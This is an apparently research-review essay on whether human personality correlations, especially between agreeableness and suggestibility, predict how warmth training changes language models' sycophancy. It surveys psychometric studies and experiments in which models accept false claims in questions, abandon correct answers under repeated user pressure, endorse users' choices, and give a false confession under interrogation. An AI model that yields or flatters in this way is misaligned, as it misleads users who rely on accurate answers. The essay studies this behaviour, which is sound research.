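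If the difference is real, it is probably because people give in for different reasons in the two situations. The questioners in the television studio didn't have to remember anything, and they knew exactly what the host wanted. They only had to decide whether to go along, so a wish to please or a sense of duty could sway them.

In the suggestibility interview, people's answers also depend on how sure they are of their memory. Wanting to please the interviewer doesn't clearly lead people to accept a false detail, because the interviewer appears to want accurate answers. After the interviewer criticises their answers, people can also change them for fear of more criticism, and friendly people aren't necessarily fearful.

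A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that yielding depends on the wish to please, uncertain memory and fear of criticism, and that these are independent of one another. Suppose also that agreeableness correlates at 0.4 with the wish to please and not at all with the other two. Then

correlation of agreeableness with yielding = 0.4 × √(share of the variance in yielding due to the wish to please)

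If the wish to please accounts for 40% of the variance in obedience, agreeableness will correlate with obedience at about 0.25. If it accounts for 5% of the variance in answers to leading questions, the correlation will be about 0.09, which a study of 60 people would almost certainly miss. These figures are illustrative, but they show that the same trait can matter in one test of yielding and be very hard to detect in another.

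The different kinds of yielding still overlap. In *Personal versus impersonal relationship compliance and their relationship with personality* (2008), Gudjonsson, Sigurdsson and colleagues asked 1,461 Icelandic students about complying in personal and impersonal relationships. The answers formed two distinct factors, but both correlated with the Gudjonsson Compliance Scale, neuroticism and self-esteem. The researchers concluded that someone who complies in one situation is more likely to comply in others.

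### Do traits change together?

All of these studies compare people who already differ, whereas fine-tuning changes a single model. Psychologists call it "correlated change" when people who rise more than expected on one trait also tend to do so on another.

Klimstra, Bleidorn and colleagues (2013), in *Correlated change of Big Five personality traits across the lifespan*, studied this in 14,886 Germans who answered a short Big Five questionnaire in 2005 and again in 2009. The table gives their results for the whole sample. Emotional stability is the reverse of neuroticism.

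| Pair of traits | Correlation in 2005 | Correlated change by 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion and openness | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Extraversion and conscientiousness | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Emotional stability and extraversion | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Openness and conscientiousness | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Openness and agreeableness | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Emotional stability and agreeableness | 0.11 | 0.09 |
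| Emotional stability and conscientiousness | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Extraversion and agreeableness | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Emotional stability and openness | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The two columns correlate at about 0.98. A forecaster who knew only the 2005 correlations would have ranked the later changes almost perfectly but overestimated their size by about 30%. This is good evidence that correlations between people's traits can predict which of those traits change together.

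But the researchers in this study did not try to change any trait. Starting a career or a family might make someone both more agreeable and more conscientious, and Klimstra and colleagues suggest broad causes of this kind.

Part of the pattern may also come from how people answer questionnaires. The survey had only three items per trait, and all ten correlations between trait changes were positive, as would happen if some people described themselves more favourably the second time. In a second study, with 174 adolescents, those with higher intelligence scores showed less correlated change, perhaps because some of the others had trouble telling the traits apart.

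Traits that are correlated across people don't always change together. Agreeableness and conscientiousness correlated at 0.30 among the adolescents at age 12, but changes in the two traits by age 17 were not significantly correlated. Soto and John had earlier followed a small group of female graduates from age 21 to 61 and found no correlated change between any of the Big Five traits.

### Changing a trait on purpose

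Intervention studies are a closer parallel to fine-tuning. *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (2017) combined 207 studies, mostly of clinical treatments, and found an average change of d = 0.37 over about 24 weeks. Therapy changed emotional stability most, followed by extraversion. These two traits also correlate in the German survey, but therapy may have changed both by relieving depression or anxiety.

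In *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention*, Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues (2021) let people choose which trait to change. A smartphone chatbot then coached them for three months with information, feedback and everyday tasks. According to *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention promote*, the trial had 1,523 participants, and coached participants reported more change in their chosen trait than the control group did. People who knew the participants also noticed a change in those who wanted to increase a trait (d = 0.35), but no significant change in those who wanted to decrease one (d = −0.22).

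The trial provides little evidence about agreeableness because few participants chose to change it. According to figures from the article quoted by Bownds (2021), 4.1% of participants (about 62 people) wanted to become more agreeable and 6.4% wanted to become less so.

A small trial of coaching in conscientiousness did measure a trait it hadn't targeted, neuroticism. *Improving conscientiousness through a smartphone app and telecoaching intervention* reports results for 44 people, some with multiple sclerosis and some healthy older adults. Conscientiousness rose by 0.93 standard deviations in the coached group, but the treatment had no significant effect on neuroticism. This is little evidence against spillover, because the German correlation of 0.09 between conscientiousness and emotional stability predicts a change of only about 0.08 standard deviations, which is too small for a trial of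 this size to detect.

The clearest case of other traits changing along with agreeableness comes from Nathan Hudson, a psychologist at Southern Methodist University. The university's *A surprising way to tamp down ugly Dark Triad personality traits* describes tasks he designed to make people more agreeable, such as asking a stranger about themselves or giving money to charity instead of spending it. After four months, participants scored lower on Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others), narcissism and psychopathy, even if they had said they wanted more of these traits.

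The direction of the change fits the human correlations, since agreeable people tend to score lower on all three traits. But these traits involve callousness and selfishness, so the result may partly be the same increase in agreeableness measured under other names. By analogy, one would forecast that warmth training makes a chatbot less prone to manipulative flattery. That forecast does not cover whether the chatbot would agree with a user to avoid an argument.

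Hudson found that some human interventions, like fine-tuning, don't depend on a wish to change. In one experiment, more than 400 students chose a trait to work on, but half unknowingly received tasks for a different one (Neuroscience News, *Which Personality Traits Can Be Improved Without Personal Motivation?*). Tasks such as starting assignments early made people more conscientious whether or not they had chosen that goal, according to Hudson's account for SMU.

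Researchers need a control group to show that changing one trait in people also changes others. *What Explains Personality Change Intervention Effects?* covers three studies, with 2,094 participants in total, of interventions aimed at either self-improvement or self-acceptance. People on a waiting list changed about as much as those who received the interventions. Without that comparison, researchers could mistake changes that would have happened anyway for side effects of the intervention. They can make a similar mistake with drift when they fine-tune a model.

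There seems to be no published experiment that raised people's agreeableness and then measured their suggestibility. It would have to be very large. Suppose the intervention raised agreeableness by 0.37 standard deviations, the average change in the 2017 review, and that the correlation of 0.13 between the Cooperative/Agreeing scale and suggestibility were entirely causal. Suggestibility would then rise by

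0.37 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05 standard deviations

To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need nearly 7,000 people in each group.

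## Whether models know and show human trait correlations

An experiment like this is much easier to run on a language model, because researchers can train one copy and keep another for comparison. The main reason to expect human correlations to predict the result is that models may have learned them from text. Some studies test whether models know which human traits go together. Others treat each model as a respondent with its own personality and measure which traits go together across models. The answers can differ, because models may know how traits correlate in people without showing the same correlations themselves.

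### What models know about human traits

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) compares people's impressions of personality with the inner workings of one small model, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. The human data come from an online quiz in which volunteers rate fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. If characters who score high on one scale also tend to score high on another, people see the two traits as going together.

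To measure correlations between traits in the model, the researchers had it play characters from opposite ends of each trait's scale in the same situations. They recorded its activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text) and subtracted the average for one end from the average for the other. The difference is a trait direction, which goes with more or less of the trait in the activations. Two traits have a high correlation if their directions are similar.

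This gave two tables of correlations between the same 385 traits, one from people and one from the model. The Mantel statistic is the ordinary correlation between the matching entries of two such tables. Here it was 0.765 over 73,920 pairs of traits. Near-synonyms could inflate it, since a model can place "kind" near "caring" just by knowing what the words mean. When the researchers removed pairs from clusters of traits that people treat as almost interchangeable, the statistic fell only to 0.708. They also compared the tables one trait at a time and found a median correlation of 0.80.

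Naming famous characters in the prompts improved the match somewhat. On the 220 traits that allowed a comparison, the match was 0.775 when the prompts named characters and 0.635 when they gave only the trait.

However, the match is with impressions of invented people, which can be wrong. If Qwen has learned the stereotype that Nurmoja found of the cheerful, easily led person, that counts as a success under the Mantel statistic. Geng and colleagues also didn't test whether the model's behaviour depends on this structure.

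In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave several models the 20 Big Five answers of each of 816 Chinese participants and asked the models to fill in nine other questionnaires as that person would. These covered topics such as stress, anxiety, coping and resilience, but not suggestibility or trait compliance. The correlations between scales in the models' answers closely followed those in the human answers, with an R² above 0.88.

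But every model made the correlations too strong. For Gemini 2.5 the slope was 1.42, so a human correlation of 0.30 became about 0.43. Liu and colleagues think this happens because the models leave out the random error in people's answers. This is plausible, since if two scales each have a reliability of 0.70, removing the error multiplies their correlation by 1/0.70, or about 1.43. The design probably contributes too, because the models predicted every answer from the same 20 numbers and had no other information about the person that could make the predicted scales diverge.

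Exaggeration does little harm if a forecaster only wants a ranking, but invented links between things that are unrelated in people would be a bigger problem. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer a workplace survey in the role of real Lithuanian employees. The models got the direction of the human relationships right, but their answers were too uniform, and statistical methods with no language model reproduced the data at least as well. They also tested seven indirect effects, in which one attitude influences another through a third, that were absent from the human data. Four of these were significant in the models' answers. A model could likewise associate agreeableness with suggestibility when the human evidence shows little or no link.

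Models can also estimate correlations when asked directly. *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* (Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 249 pairs of questionnaire statements. The estimates of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, both released in 2024, correlated with the real values at 0.78 and 0.80. Claude's average error was smaller than that of about 95% of the individual academics in the study. But the median guess of a group of lay people correlated more strongly, at 0.88, so lay people collectively have much of this knowledge too.

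Some of what models seem to know about trait correlations may be knowledge of words rather than of people. For 82% of the Big Five statements in *Rethinking psychometrics through LLMs*, the statement that correlated most strongly with it in human data was also among the three closest to it in meaning. *What are we really measuring?* argues that the wording of questionnaires shapes their correlations so much that software can predict them without any data on people. Similarity of meaning can't fully explain what models know, because the models of Liu and colleagues did much better than a program that relied on it. The two kinds of knowledge would be hard to separate for agreeableness and trait compliance, because their questionnaires sometimes include questions with nearly the same meaning.

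### How response bias distorts scores and correlations

To find out which traits go together in models themselves, researchers usually give many models the same questionnaire and correlate the scores across models. This works only if the scores reflect the traits.

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) compared 56 models' answers to a 300-item Big Five questionnaire with those of 20,993 people. A good questionnaire mixes forward-keyed statements, where agreement means more of the trait, with reverse-keyed ones, where it means less. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. If a respondent agrees with both, their answers probably reflect a habit of agreeing rather than how neurotic they are.

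Meyer and colleagues describe each answer with a simple formula:

answer = m + k × (θ − m) + b + random error

Here m is the midpoint of the answer scale, θ is the respondent's level of the trait, and k is +1 for a forward-keyed statement and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias b is a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale regardless of the statement's content. A high trait level raises answers to forward-keyed statements and lowers answers to reverse-keyed ones, while a positive bias raises both.

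The two influences therefore leave different traces. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, their average answers to the two sets of statements correlate negatively, and if they differ mainly in bias, the correlation is positive. In people it ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 across the Big Five. In models it ranged from +0.61 to +0.81. Leaving random error aside, the share of the variance due to bias is

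share due to bias = (1 + correlation) / 2

For agreeableness, that gives about 16% in people and 81% in models. Over all five traits, the ranges were 9–16% and 81–90%.

The ten proprietary models had less bias than the open ones, but still had more bias than the median person on three of the five traits. Some models leaned towards agreeing with everything and others towards disagreeing, so sycophancy does not obviously explain the bias. Five models answered all 300 statements with the same number.

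Scoring a questionnaire means flipping the answers to reverse-keyed statements and taking the average. If p is the proportion of reverse-keyed statements, the formula implies

score = θ + (1 − 2p) × b

Reverse-keying half the statements cancels out the bias, but if none are reverse-keyed, all of it goes into the score. A model that tends to agree with everything will then look both agreeable and suggestible, and one that tends to disagree will look like neither, so the two traits will correlate across models even if they are unrelated.

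The table shows the correlation this would create between two unrelated traits, assuming that bias accounts for 12% of the variance in people and 85% in models, that each respondent has the same bias on both questionnaires, and that there is no random error.

| Reverse-keyed statements in both questionnaires | False correlation in people | False correlation in models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.85 |
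| 15% | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| 30% | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

The Gudjonsson Compliance Scale is in the second row because only three of its 20 statements are reverse-keyed. Giving it to a set of language models along with an equally unbalanced measure of agreeableness could produce a strong correlation that would not be evidence about either trait. The distortion would probably be smaller in practice, because Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was less consistent between different types of instrument than within one.

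The usual reliability checks don't detect this. On questionnaires with few or no reverse-keyed statements, the models' Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which psychologists would normally take as a sign of a well-measured trait. On balanced questionnaires, alpha fell to around zero. Balancing a questionnaire therefore removes the false correlation, but there may be very little trait left to measure.

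Other habits also affect many scores at once. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variance in scores. Models at one end were more likely to endorse statements about feelings and inner experience, and less likely to endorse socially desirable ones. A model trained to deny having feelings will reject statements about both sympathy and fear, so both scores will fall. This explanation is only partial, because the meaning of the statements explained about 22% of the variation in how they related to the dimension. Some of the rest may come from the response bias that Meyer and colleagues describe.

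We should therefore expect the Big Five structure to fit models' answers badly, and *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports that it does. Models also differ less than people do. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), their agreeableness scores were generally higher than people's and closer together. As with Nurmoja's students, this narrow range makes a real correlation harder to detect, so questionnaires can miss real correlations as well as produce false ones.

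### Self-descriptions and behaviour

One objection to these studies is that human questionnaires ask about parties and friendships, which mean little for a chatbot. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about chatbot behaviour, such as giving more background than the user asked for. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. Factor analysis produced five dimensions: Responsiveness, Deference, Guardedness, Boldness and Verbosity.

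Models that described themselves as more agreeable on a standard Big Five questionnaire tended to describe themselves as less deferential (correlation −0.42), contrary to the popular assumption about people. But this was one of 25 correlations between the new dimensions and the Big Five, and none was significant after correcting for the number of tests. Even without that correction, its 95% confidence interval is about −0.70 to −0.03.

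The result would be a poor test of the human forecast even with more models. A high Deference score means that a model describes itself as keeping to the user's request and withholding its own judgement, which is different from giving up an opinion under pressure. The scores also ran only from 1.01 to 1.98 on a five-point scale, so the models differed only in how firmly they rejected that description.

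Contreras then compared the self-descriptions with behaviour. The models responded to 20 everyday requests, and 151 people rated a sample of the responses on the same five dimensions. On average, self-descriptions and ratings correlated at 0.09. For Deference the correlation was −0.10, with an interval from −0.54 to 0.23. The ratings of deference were noisy, with a reliability of 0.31, so even a perfect self-description could have correlated with them at only about 0.55. Guardedness provides stronger evidence, because raters agreed on it more than on any other dimension, and its correlation was still −0.14. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but raters judged it far more guarded than average.

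The models' answers to the new questionnaire were internally consistent, with an alpha of at least 0.93 on every dimension, but their self-descriptions were mostly inaccurate. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports a similar gap between self-reports and behaviour.

In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour without using models' self-descriptions. They analysed 27,803 records of 80 models working as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. The team measured what the agents did at each step and which kinds of words they used, adjusted for the task and the software around the model, and kept the features that were stable for a given model. They then used factor analysis to reduce these features to six dimensions.

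Zhao and colleagues matched four of the six with Big Five traits and compared them with the models' questionnaire scores. The one matched with agreeableness is called Responsible, but it measures cooperative and polite wording, such as "we", "please" and "thanks". It correlated at −0.20 with self-reported agreeableness, which was the strongest correlation among the matched pairs but in the wrong direction. The p-value of 0.11 implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.42 to 0.05. According to Zhao and colleagues, people's self-reported traits correlate with matching behaviour at about 0.30.

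The agents' behaviours also group differently from people's. Making plans and thinking before acting both belong to conscientiousness in people, but in the agents they formed separate dimensions. Newer models plan more than older ones (r = 0.42 with release date) and think slightly less before acting (r = −0.24).

### From differences between models to the effects of training

Even if researchers measured behaviour well and found that warmer models give way more often, this would be weak evidence about what happens when a company trains one model to be warmer.

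Contreras tested only 25 models, and in a sample that small a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant at the 5% level. The models are also related, because companies reuse training data and methods from one model to the next. The 25 models came from 17 developers. If each developer counted only once, the threshold would rise to about 0.48, and the Deference result would miss it even before correction for multiple tests. The Verbosity dimension also changed considerably when Contreras repeated the factor analysis without OpenAI's four models.

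That calculation is too pessimistic if models from the same company differ as much as unrelated ones, and sometimes they do. On the main dimension that Plisiecki and colleagues found, GPT-5.4-Pro had the lowest score, −10.34, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and the highest score was 8.05. The effective sample size is probably between the number of developers and the number of models, but nobody knows its exact value.

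A larger sample wouldn't remove common causes, such as a model's age. In the agent data, release date correlates at 0.42 with planning and at −0.68 with polite, cooperative wording. If age were the only connection between these two behaviours, their correlation across models would be

0.42 × −0.68 ≈ −0.29

Training a model to say "please" might not affect its planning at all, although a forecaster might infer from the correlation that the model would plan less. This is another of Rohrer's forks, because companies have changed how they train models over the years, and those changes can affect both behaviours.

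Developers' priorities can even reverse the sign of a correlation. Suppose that warmth training raises sycophancy by 0.2 standard deviations, but the companies that do the most warmth training also train hardest against sycophancy, which lowers it by 0.5. The warmest models will then be the least sycophantic, by 0.3 standard deviations. A company that sees this pattern and trains its own model for warmth alone will get a more sycophantic model. To avoid such common causes, researchers can train copies of a single model towards one trait each and apply factor analysis to the resulting changes.

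## How models yield to leading questions and repeated pressure

Researchers also need to measure how readily each copy yields to leading questions and repeated pressure, whichever traits they train it towards. Psychologists can use the Gudjonsson interview. AI researchers have many tests of sycophancy, but the tests don't all measure the same thing.

### Model tests and the Gudjonsson interview

In some tests, the user suggests a wrong answer in the question, for example by adding "I think the answer is B" to a quiz question. This resembles the first round of the Gudjonsson interview, which produces Yield 1. In other tests, the model answers first and the user objects, for example by asking "Are you sure?" The objection is like the interviewer's false criticism, so the number of answers that change is comparable to Shift. If the user objects and also names a wrong answer, the closest human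 score is Yield 2.

No published study seems to have given a language model the Gudjonsson scales themselves. This would be easy to do, but the scores would be hard to interpret because the interview relies on people forgetting parts of the story. A model that still has the story in its prompt can look up every detail, so Yield 1 would mostly measure reading comprehension.

Models also have no obvious counterpart to anxiety or fear of the interviewer, which may explain much of Shift in people, but they can still produce the same behaviour. Balko, in *Why would ChatGPT "confess" to a crime it didn't commit?*, describes how Paul Heaton, a criminal justice researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, used police interrogation techniques to get a false confession from ChatGPT. Saul Kassin, who devised the computer-crash experiment, told The Intercept (2026) that ChatGPT lacks the stress, fatigue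 and sleep deprivation that make people more likely to confess falsely. We can't tell from one demonstration how often this happens, but it suggests that models and people can yield for different reasons.

Models seem to yield to both leading questions and repeated pressure partly because they are uncertain. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, call a model suggestible if merely putting a claim in its prompt makes it more confident in the claim. For example, a model that knows nothing about a person might give a 60% chance that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, a 60% chance that he was born in 1990.

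In one test, a small model, Qwen3-8B, judged ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions, one at a time. The probabilities it gave to competing answers often added up to more than 1, which they shouldn't, and the average total was higher for questions the model had answered wrongly. Similarly, people who remember less of the story in the Gudjonsson suggestibility test accept more leading questions about it.

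### Leading questions

Everyday leading questions often end in a tag such as "right?" *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models with questions about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat or whether to rent or buy a home. The neutral version of one question was "Is Luna the better choice?", and the leading versions were "Luna is the better choice, right?" and "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" The models could only answer yes or no. Parikh asked about both options in each decision so a model's preference for one option would cancel out.

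On average, the models agreed 7.1 percentage points less often when the question included "right?" than when it was neutral. Newer models tended to resist more than older ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for example, agreed 32 points less often. The drop in agreement is surprising because, according to Parikh's summary, the UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* found more sycophancy when users made statements than when they asked questions.

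But the same models agreed more readily under other wordings. All but three of the 106 agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?", by an average of 27.3 points. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose in 105 models, and the average increase over the neutral question was 24 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 28 points less often with "right?" and 48 points more often with the settled choice. A model that discounted users' preferences would resist both wordings, so the resistance seems to depend on the form of the question.

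The effects of "right?" and "correct?" correlated at 0.89 across models, but the effects of "right?" and the settled choice correlated at only 0.29. If giving way to leading questions were a single propensity, different ways of revealing the same preference should rank the models in roughly the same order. Measurement error is unlikely to explain the 0.29, since the effects of the two tags correlated so closely.

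A sycophancy score that subtracts a neutral baseline also depends partly on how the neutral question is worded. Models said yes to "Is Luna the better choice?" 48% of the time and to "Should I go with Luna?" 71% of the time. With the second question as the baseline, and the tag question reworded to match, the average effect of "right?" went from −7.1 to −17.0 points. When the user named both cat names under consideration, the average effect was only −1.4 points.

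These decisions have no correct answer, unlike the questions in the Gudjonsson interview, so a model that agrees hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

### Repeated pressure

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, studied how models respond to repeated pressure from a user. They gave 200 questions to eight models from eight developers, with reasoning switched off so the models couldn't work through a problem before replying. Each model first answered without knowing what the user thought. The user then pushed a wrong answer, or a position on an open question, three times in increasingly direct language.

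The user pressed the claim under 13 conditions. In one, the user only repeated the claim. In eight, the user began with a fallacy, such as an appeal to authority or popularity, and in four the user expressed an emotion, such as joy or despair. The sentences that pushed the claim were otherwise identical. Two other models graded the replies. Where they agreed, the majority view of three human annotators matched their grade on 118 of 120 replies.

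The table shows how often a model endorsed the user's position in its final reply, leaving out conversations where it had done so from the start.

| Type of question | Yielding |
|---|---|
| Common and clinical facts | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzles where one clue refutes the user | 6.4% |
| Logic puzzles where 4 to 16 clues are needed | 29.7% |
| Exact values for unknowable quantities | 8.0% |
| Contested policies | 13.1% |
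| Personal choices | 77.0% |

The type of question predicted yielding far better than the language model or the kind of pressure did. Yang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results and measured its fit with McFadden's R², which is 0 for a model that predicts from the overall rate of yielding alone. The full model scored 0.523. Removing the type of question lowered this by 0.485, removing the identity of the language model by 0.139, and removing the kind of pressure by only 0.009. These figures depend on the choice of questions. In a test made up entirely of common facts, the type of question would have explained little of the variation.

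The puzzles came in 12 pairs with the same clues, but one question in each pair was much harder to check. Every model yielded more on the harder questions. On these, models yielded in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they couldn't solve and 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve. Most of the yielding therefore came from models following a confident user on problems they couldn't check, rather than abandoning answers they could work out.

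When Yang and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna reason at length, the two models solved nearly all the puzzles and never adopted the user's wrong answer. On personal choices, reasoning reduced Claude's endorsements from 44.2% to 25.2% but left GPT-5.6-Luna's at around 90%.

Models also differed widely where there was no answer to check. Grok-4.3 endorsed 38.6% of personal choices and Gemini-3-Flash endorsed 99.5%. Endorsement of contested policies ranged from 0.4% for Grok-4.3 to 51.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

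Yang and colleagues compare these results with two kinds of human conformity. Informational influence, where people follow others who may know better, resembles a model yielding on a puzzle that is too hard for it. Normative influence, where people go along with others to gain approval, resembles a model endorsing a personal choice. Agreeableness seems more likely to matter for normative influence.

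Fallacies and emotional appeals worked no better than plain repetition. Models yielded in 15.0% of conversations with plain repetition, 12.9% with fallacies and 13.2% with emotional appeals. Persistence added little, since 84% of the final concessions first appeared after the first push. The user's mood did sometimes matter. Claude Sonnet 5 endorsed 85% of personal choices after the first push, when the user was joyful, but only 30% after the second, when the user's mood had turned to despair.

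### Changing the wording of the pressure

Yang and colleagues kept the central message the same, so their results don't show whether its wording matters. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) varied the whole message. Two of the researchers each wrote six new ways of pressing a model to accept a false answer, and the team compared these with a standard contradiction. They counted only questions that the model had first answered correctly when asked in two different wordings.

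The new messages lowered average yielding by 13.2 percentage points in Qwen 3.5 4B, 22.3 in Llama 3.2 3B and 29.0 in DeepSeek-R1 8B. In Qwen, yielding ranged from 22.2 points lower than with the standard message to 8.3 points higher, depending on the new message. Each model's results come from only 23 to 37 questions, but the drop was large in all three. If a company used different wording before and after warmth training, it could mistake the effect of the wording for an effect of the training.

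In the main experiment, a user pressed these small models up to four times on facts they knew. Llama 3.2 3B adopted the false answer 95.8% of the time and Qwen 3.5 9B 55.4%, far more than the 1.3% that Yang and colleagues found for facts. Size is probably part of the reason, since the rate fell from 89.7% in the smallest Qwen model to 55.4% in the largest. The small models answered at most about a fifth of the original questions correctly in both wordings, and they may not have securely known even those they did. Results from small models may therefore exaggerate how easily a large commercial chatbot yields.

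Dutta and colleagues also tested whether models that had given in returned to the correct answer when asked again in the same conversation, which is a little like measuring delayed suggestibility. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B gave in about as often as Llama 3.2 3B, but it returned to the correct answer in all 62 cases, while Llama did so in only 24 of 300.

In a follow-up on 46 of Llama's concessions, the model gave the correct answer 16 times with the full conversation in its prompt. It did so 42 times when the prompt contained only the question and a neutral acknowledgement, so giving in had not erased the fact. The same was mostly true of the compliant Italian adults, whose later accounts contained no more false details than other people's. But unlike an interview, which can change a person's memories, a conversation does not change a model's weights.

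### When yielding appears in training

Developers first train a language model to predict a large body of text, which produces a base model. They then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which often includes supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the model to favour the preferred answer in each of many pairs. If a model learns from human writing to yield, it may also learn which human traits go with yielding, but this is less likely if yielding comes from post-training.

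Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They separated the strength of a suggestion from how firmly the model held its answer:

lead = log-probability of the model's answer − log-probability of the suggested answer

push = lead without the suggestion − lead with it

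The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a suggestion has a push of 2 on both a base model and the assistant built from it, but the base model's lead is 1 and the assistant's is 4. The base model will normally switch and the assistant won't, even though the suggestion affected both equally. Post-training made the lead two to twenty times larger, so assistants can look less suggestible than they are.

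The base models already responded to claims in the question, and claims from a professor influenced them more than claims from an unreliable stranger. Yao and colleagues checked ten such differences in every lineage and dataset, and the direction was the same before and after post-training in 196 of 200 cases. Some of the effect had little to do with trust, since the sentence "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement of B.

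When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers, but the post-trained models gave up more than half of their least firmly held correct answers and 6–52% of their most firmly held ones. The sentence "I think the answer is X" overturned 12–52% of the post-trained models' correct answers when it came with the question and 61–100% when it came as a reply.

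Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, reach a partly different conclusion from 741 saved versions of models in 30 lineages. They wrote a verdict on a moral question into the conversation as if the model had given it, and then had the user object. To isolate the effect of the objection, they took the rate at which the model changed the verdict after an objection and subtracted the rate after a neutral remark. This control matters because some models often changed their verdicts without any pressure.

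In most lineages, models yielded to both opinions and objections before post-training began. In OLMo-3 7B, the effect of an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, when developers added instruction data late in pretraining. In Apertus v1 8B, the effect stayed low until supervised fine-tuning raised it from 10 to 27 points. Across lineages, the effect changed by a median of 11 points, up or down, between the base model and the finished assistant.

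The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. A model may give up a verdict that researchers wrote for it more easily than an answer it gave itself, and in the study by Yao and colleagues even some base models gave up loosely held answers. A behaviour that appears before post-training doesn't necessarily come from ordinary human writing, since the OLMo-3 base model had already trained on instruction data. The human forecast is more likely to hold for claims in the question than for objections, because both studies found that most or all base models respond to such claims.

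Huang and Cai also found that post-training largely determines which questions a model yields on. Hermes-3 and one of Meta's assistants come from the same Llama 3.1 base model. Both judged a story about someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The user's opposing opinion raised the probability of a changed verdict from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes-3, but only from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's model. Two models with similar average scores can therefore have different weaknesses, and a test with few questions may miss them.

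### Emotional warmth and giving up a belief

In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) measured emotional warmth separately from yielding. They gave nine models an invented profile of the user, with details such as age, job and Big Five traits, and compared the models' answers with and without it. Another model judged which answer in each pair showed more of a given quality. If it picked the answer written with the profile 50% of the time, the profile made no difference.

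| Situation | Personalised answer more validating | Personalised answer more accepting of the user's view |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 65.8% | 26.8% |
| Moral judgement | 63.8% | 50.9% |
| Debate, after the user disagrees | – | 72.6% |

The last column refers to how the user framed the problem for advice and moral judgement, and to openness to the user's position for debate. In personal advice, the models became more validating but also challenged the user's framing more often, whereas in debates they became more open to the user's position. Kelley and Riedl think the difference depends on whether the model acts as an adviser or a peer.

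A model can sound more open without switching sides. In a further test, Qwen3 235B defended a position over ten rounds against another copy of itself. It became more likely to switch sides as the rounds went on, perhaps because each round brought new arguments rather than the scripted repetition that Yang and colleagues used. Knowing the opponent's profile didn't significantly change how often it switched. It switched more often when the opponent argued from invented personal experience, but those rebuttals also had different content, so they may have been more persuasive for that reason.

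The study shows that answers can become more validating without becoming more accepting of the user's view. A kinder tone therefore doesn't inevitably cause the extra sycophancy that Ibrahim and colleagues found after warmth training. However, the profiles described the user, so the study doesn't show what happens when a model itself becomes warmer.

### A separate forecast for each kind of yielding

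Something similar may be true of people. Bain and Baxter suggest that the Gudjonsson interview measures two types of suggestibility, with first answers depending mainly on stable cognitive factors and later answers depending more on the interviewer. A forecast about agreeableness should say which kind of yielding it covers. The table matches model behaviours with the closest human measures, using correlations from Nurmoja's students and the fake game show.

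| Model behaviour | Closest human measure | Correlation with agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a false claim in the question | Yield 1 | −0.05 |
| Adopts the user's wrong answer after an objection | Yield 2 | 0.06 |
| Changes its answer after "Are you sure?" | Shift | 0.01 |
| Carries out a harmful request | Obedience on the game show | 0.26 |
| Endorses a personal choice | None in these studies | – |

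These correlations come from small samples, so they are imprecise. Taken at face value, they predict that making a model more agreeable will barely affect the first three behaviours and will slightly increase compliance with harmful requests. They make no prediction about endorsement of personal choices. More endorsement would be unsurprising, because being supportive is close to what agreeableness means, so it would be little evidence of greater suggestibility.

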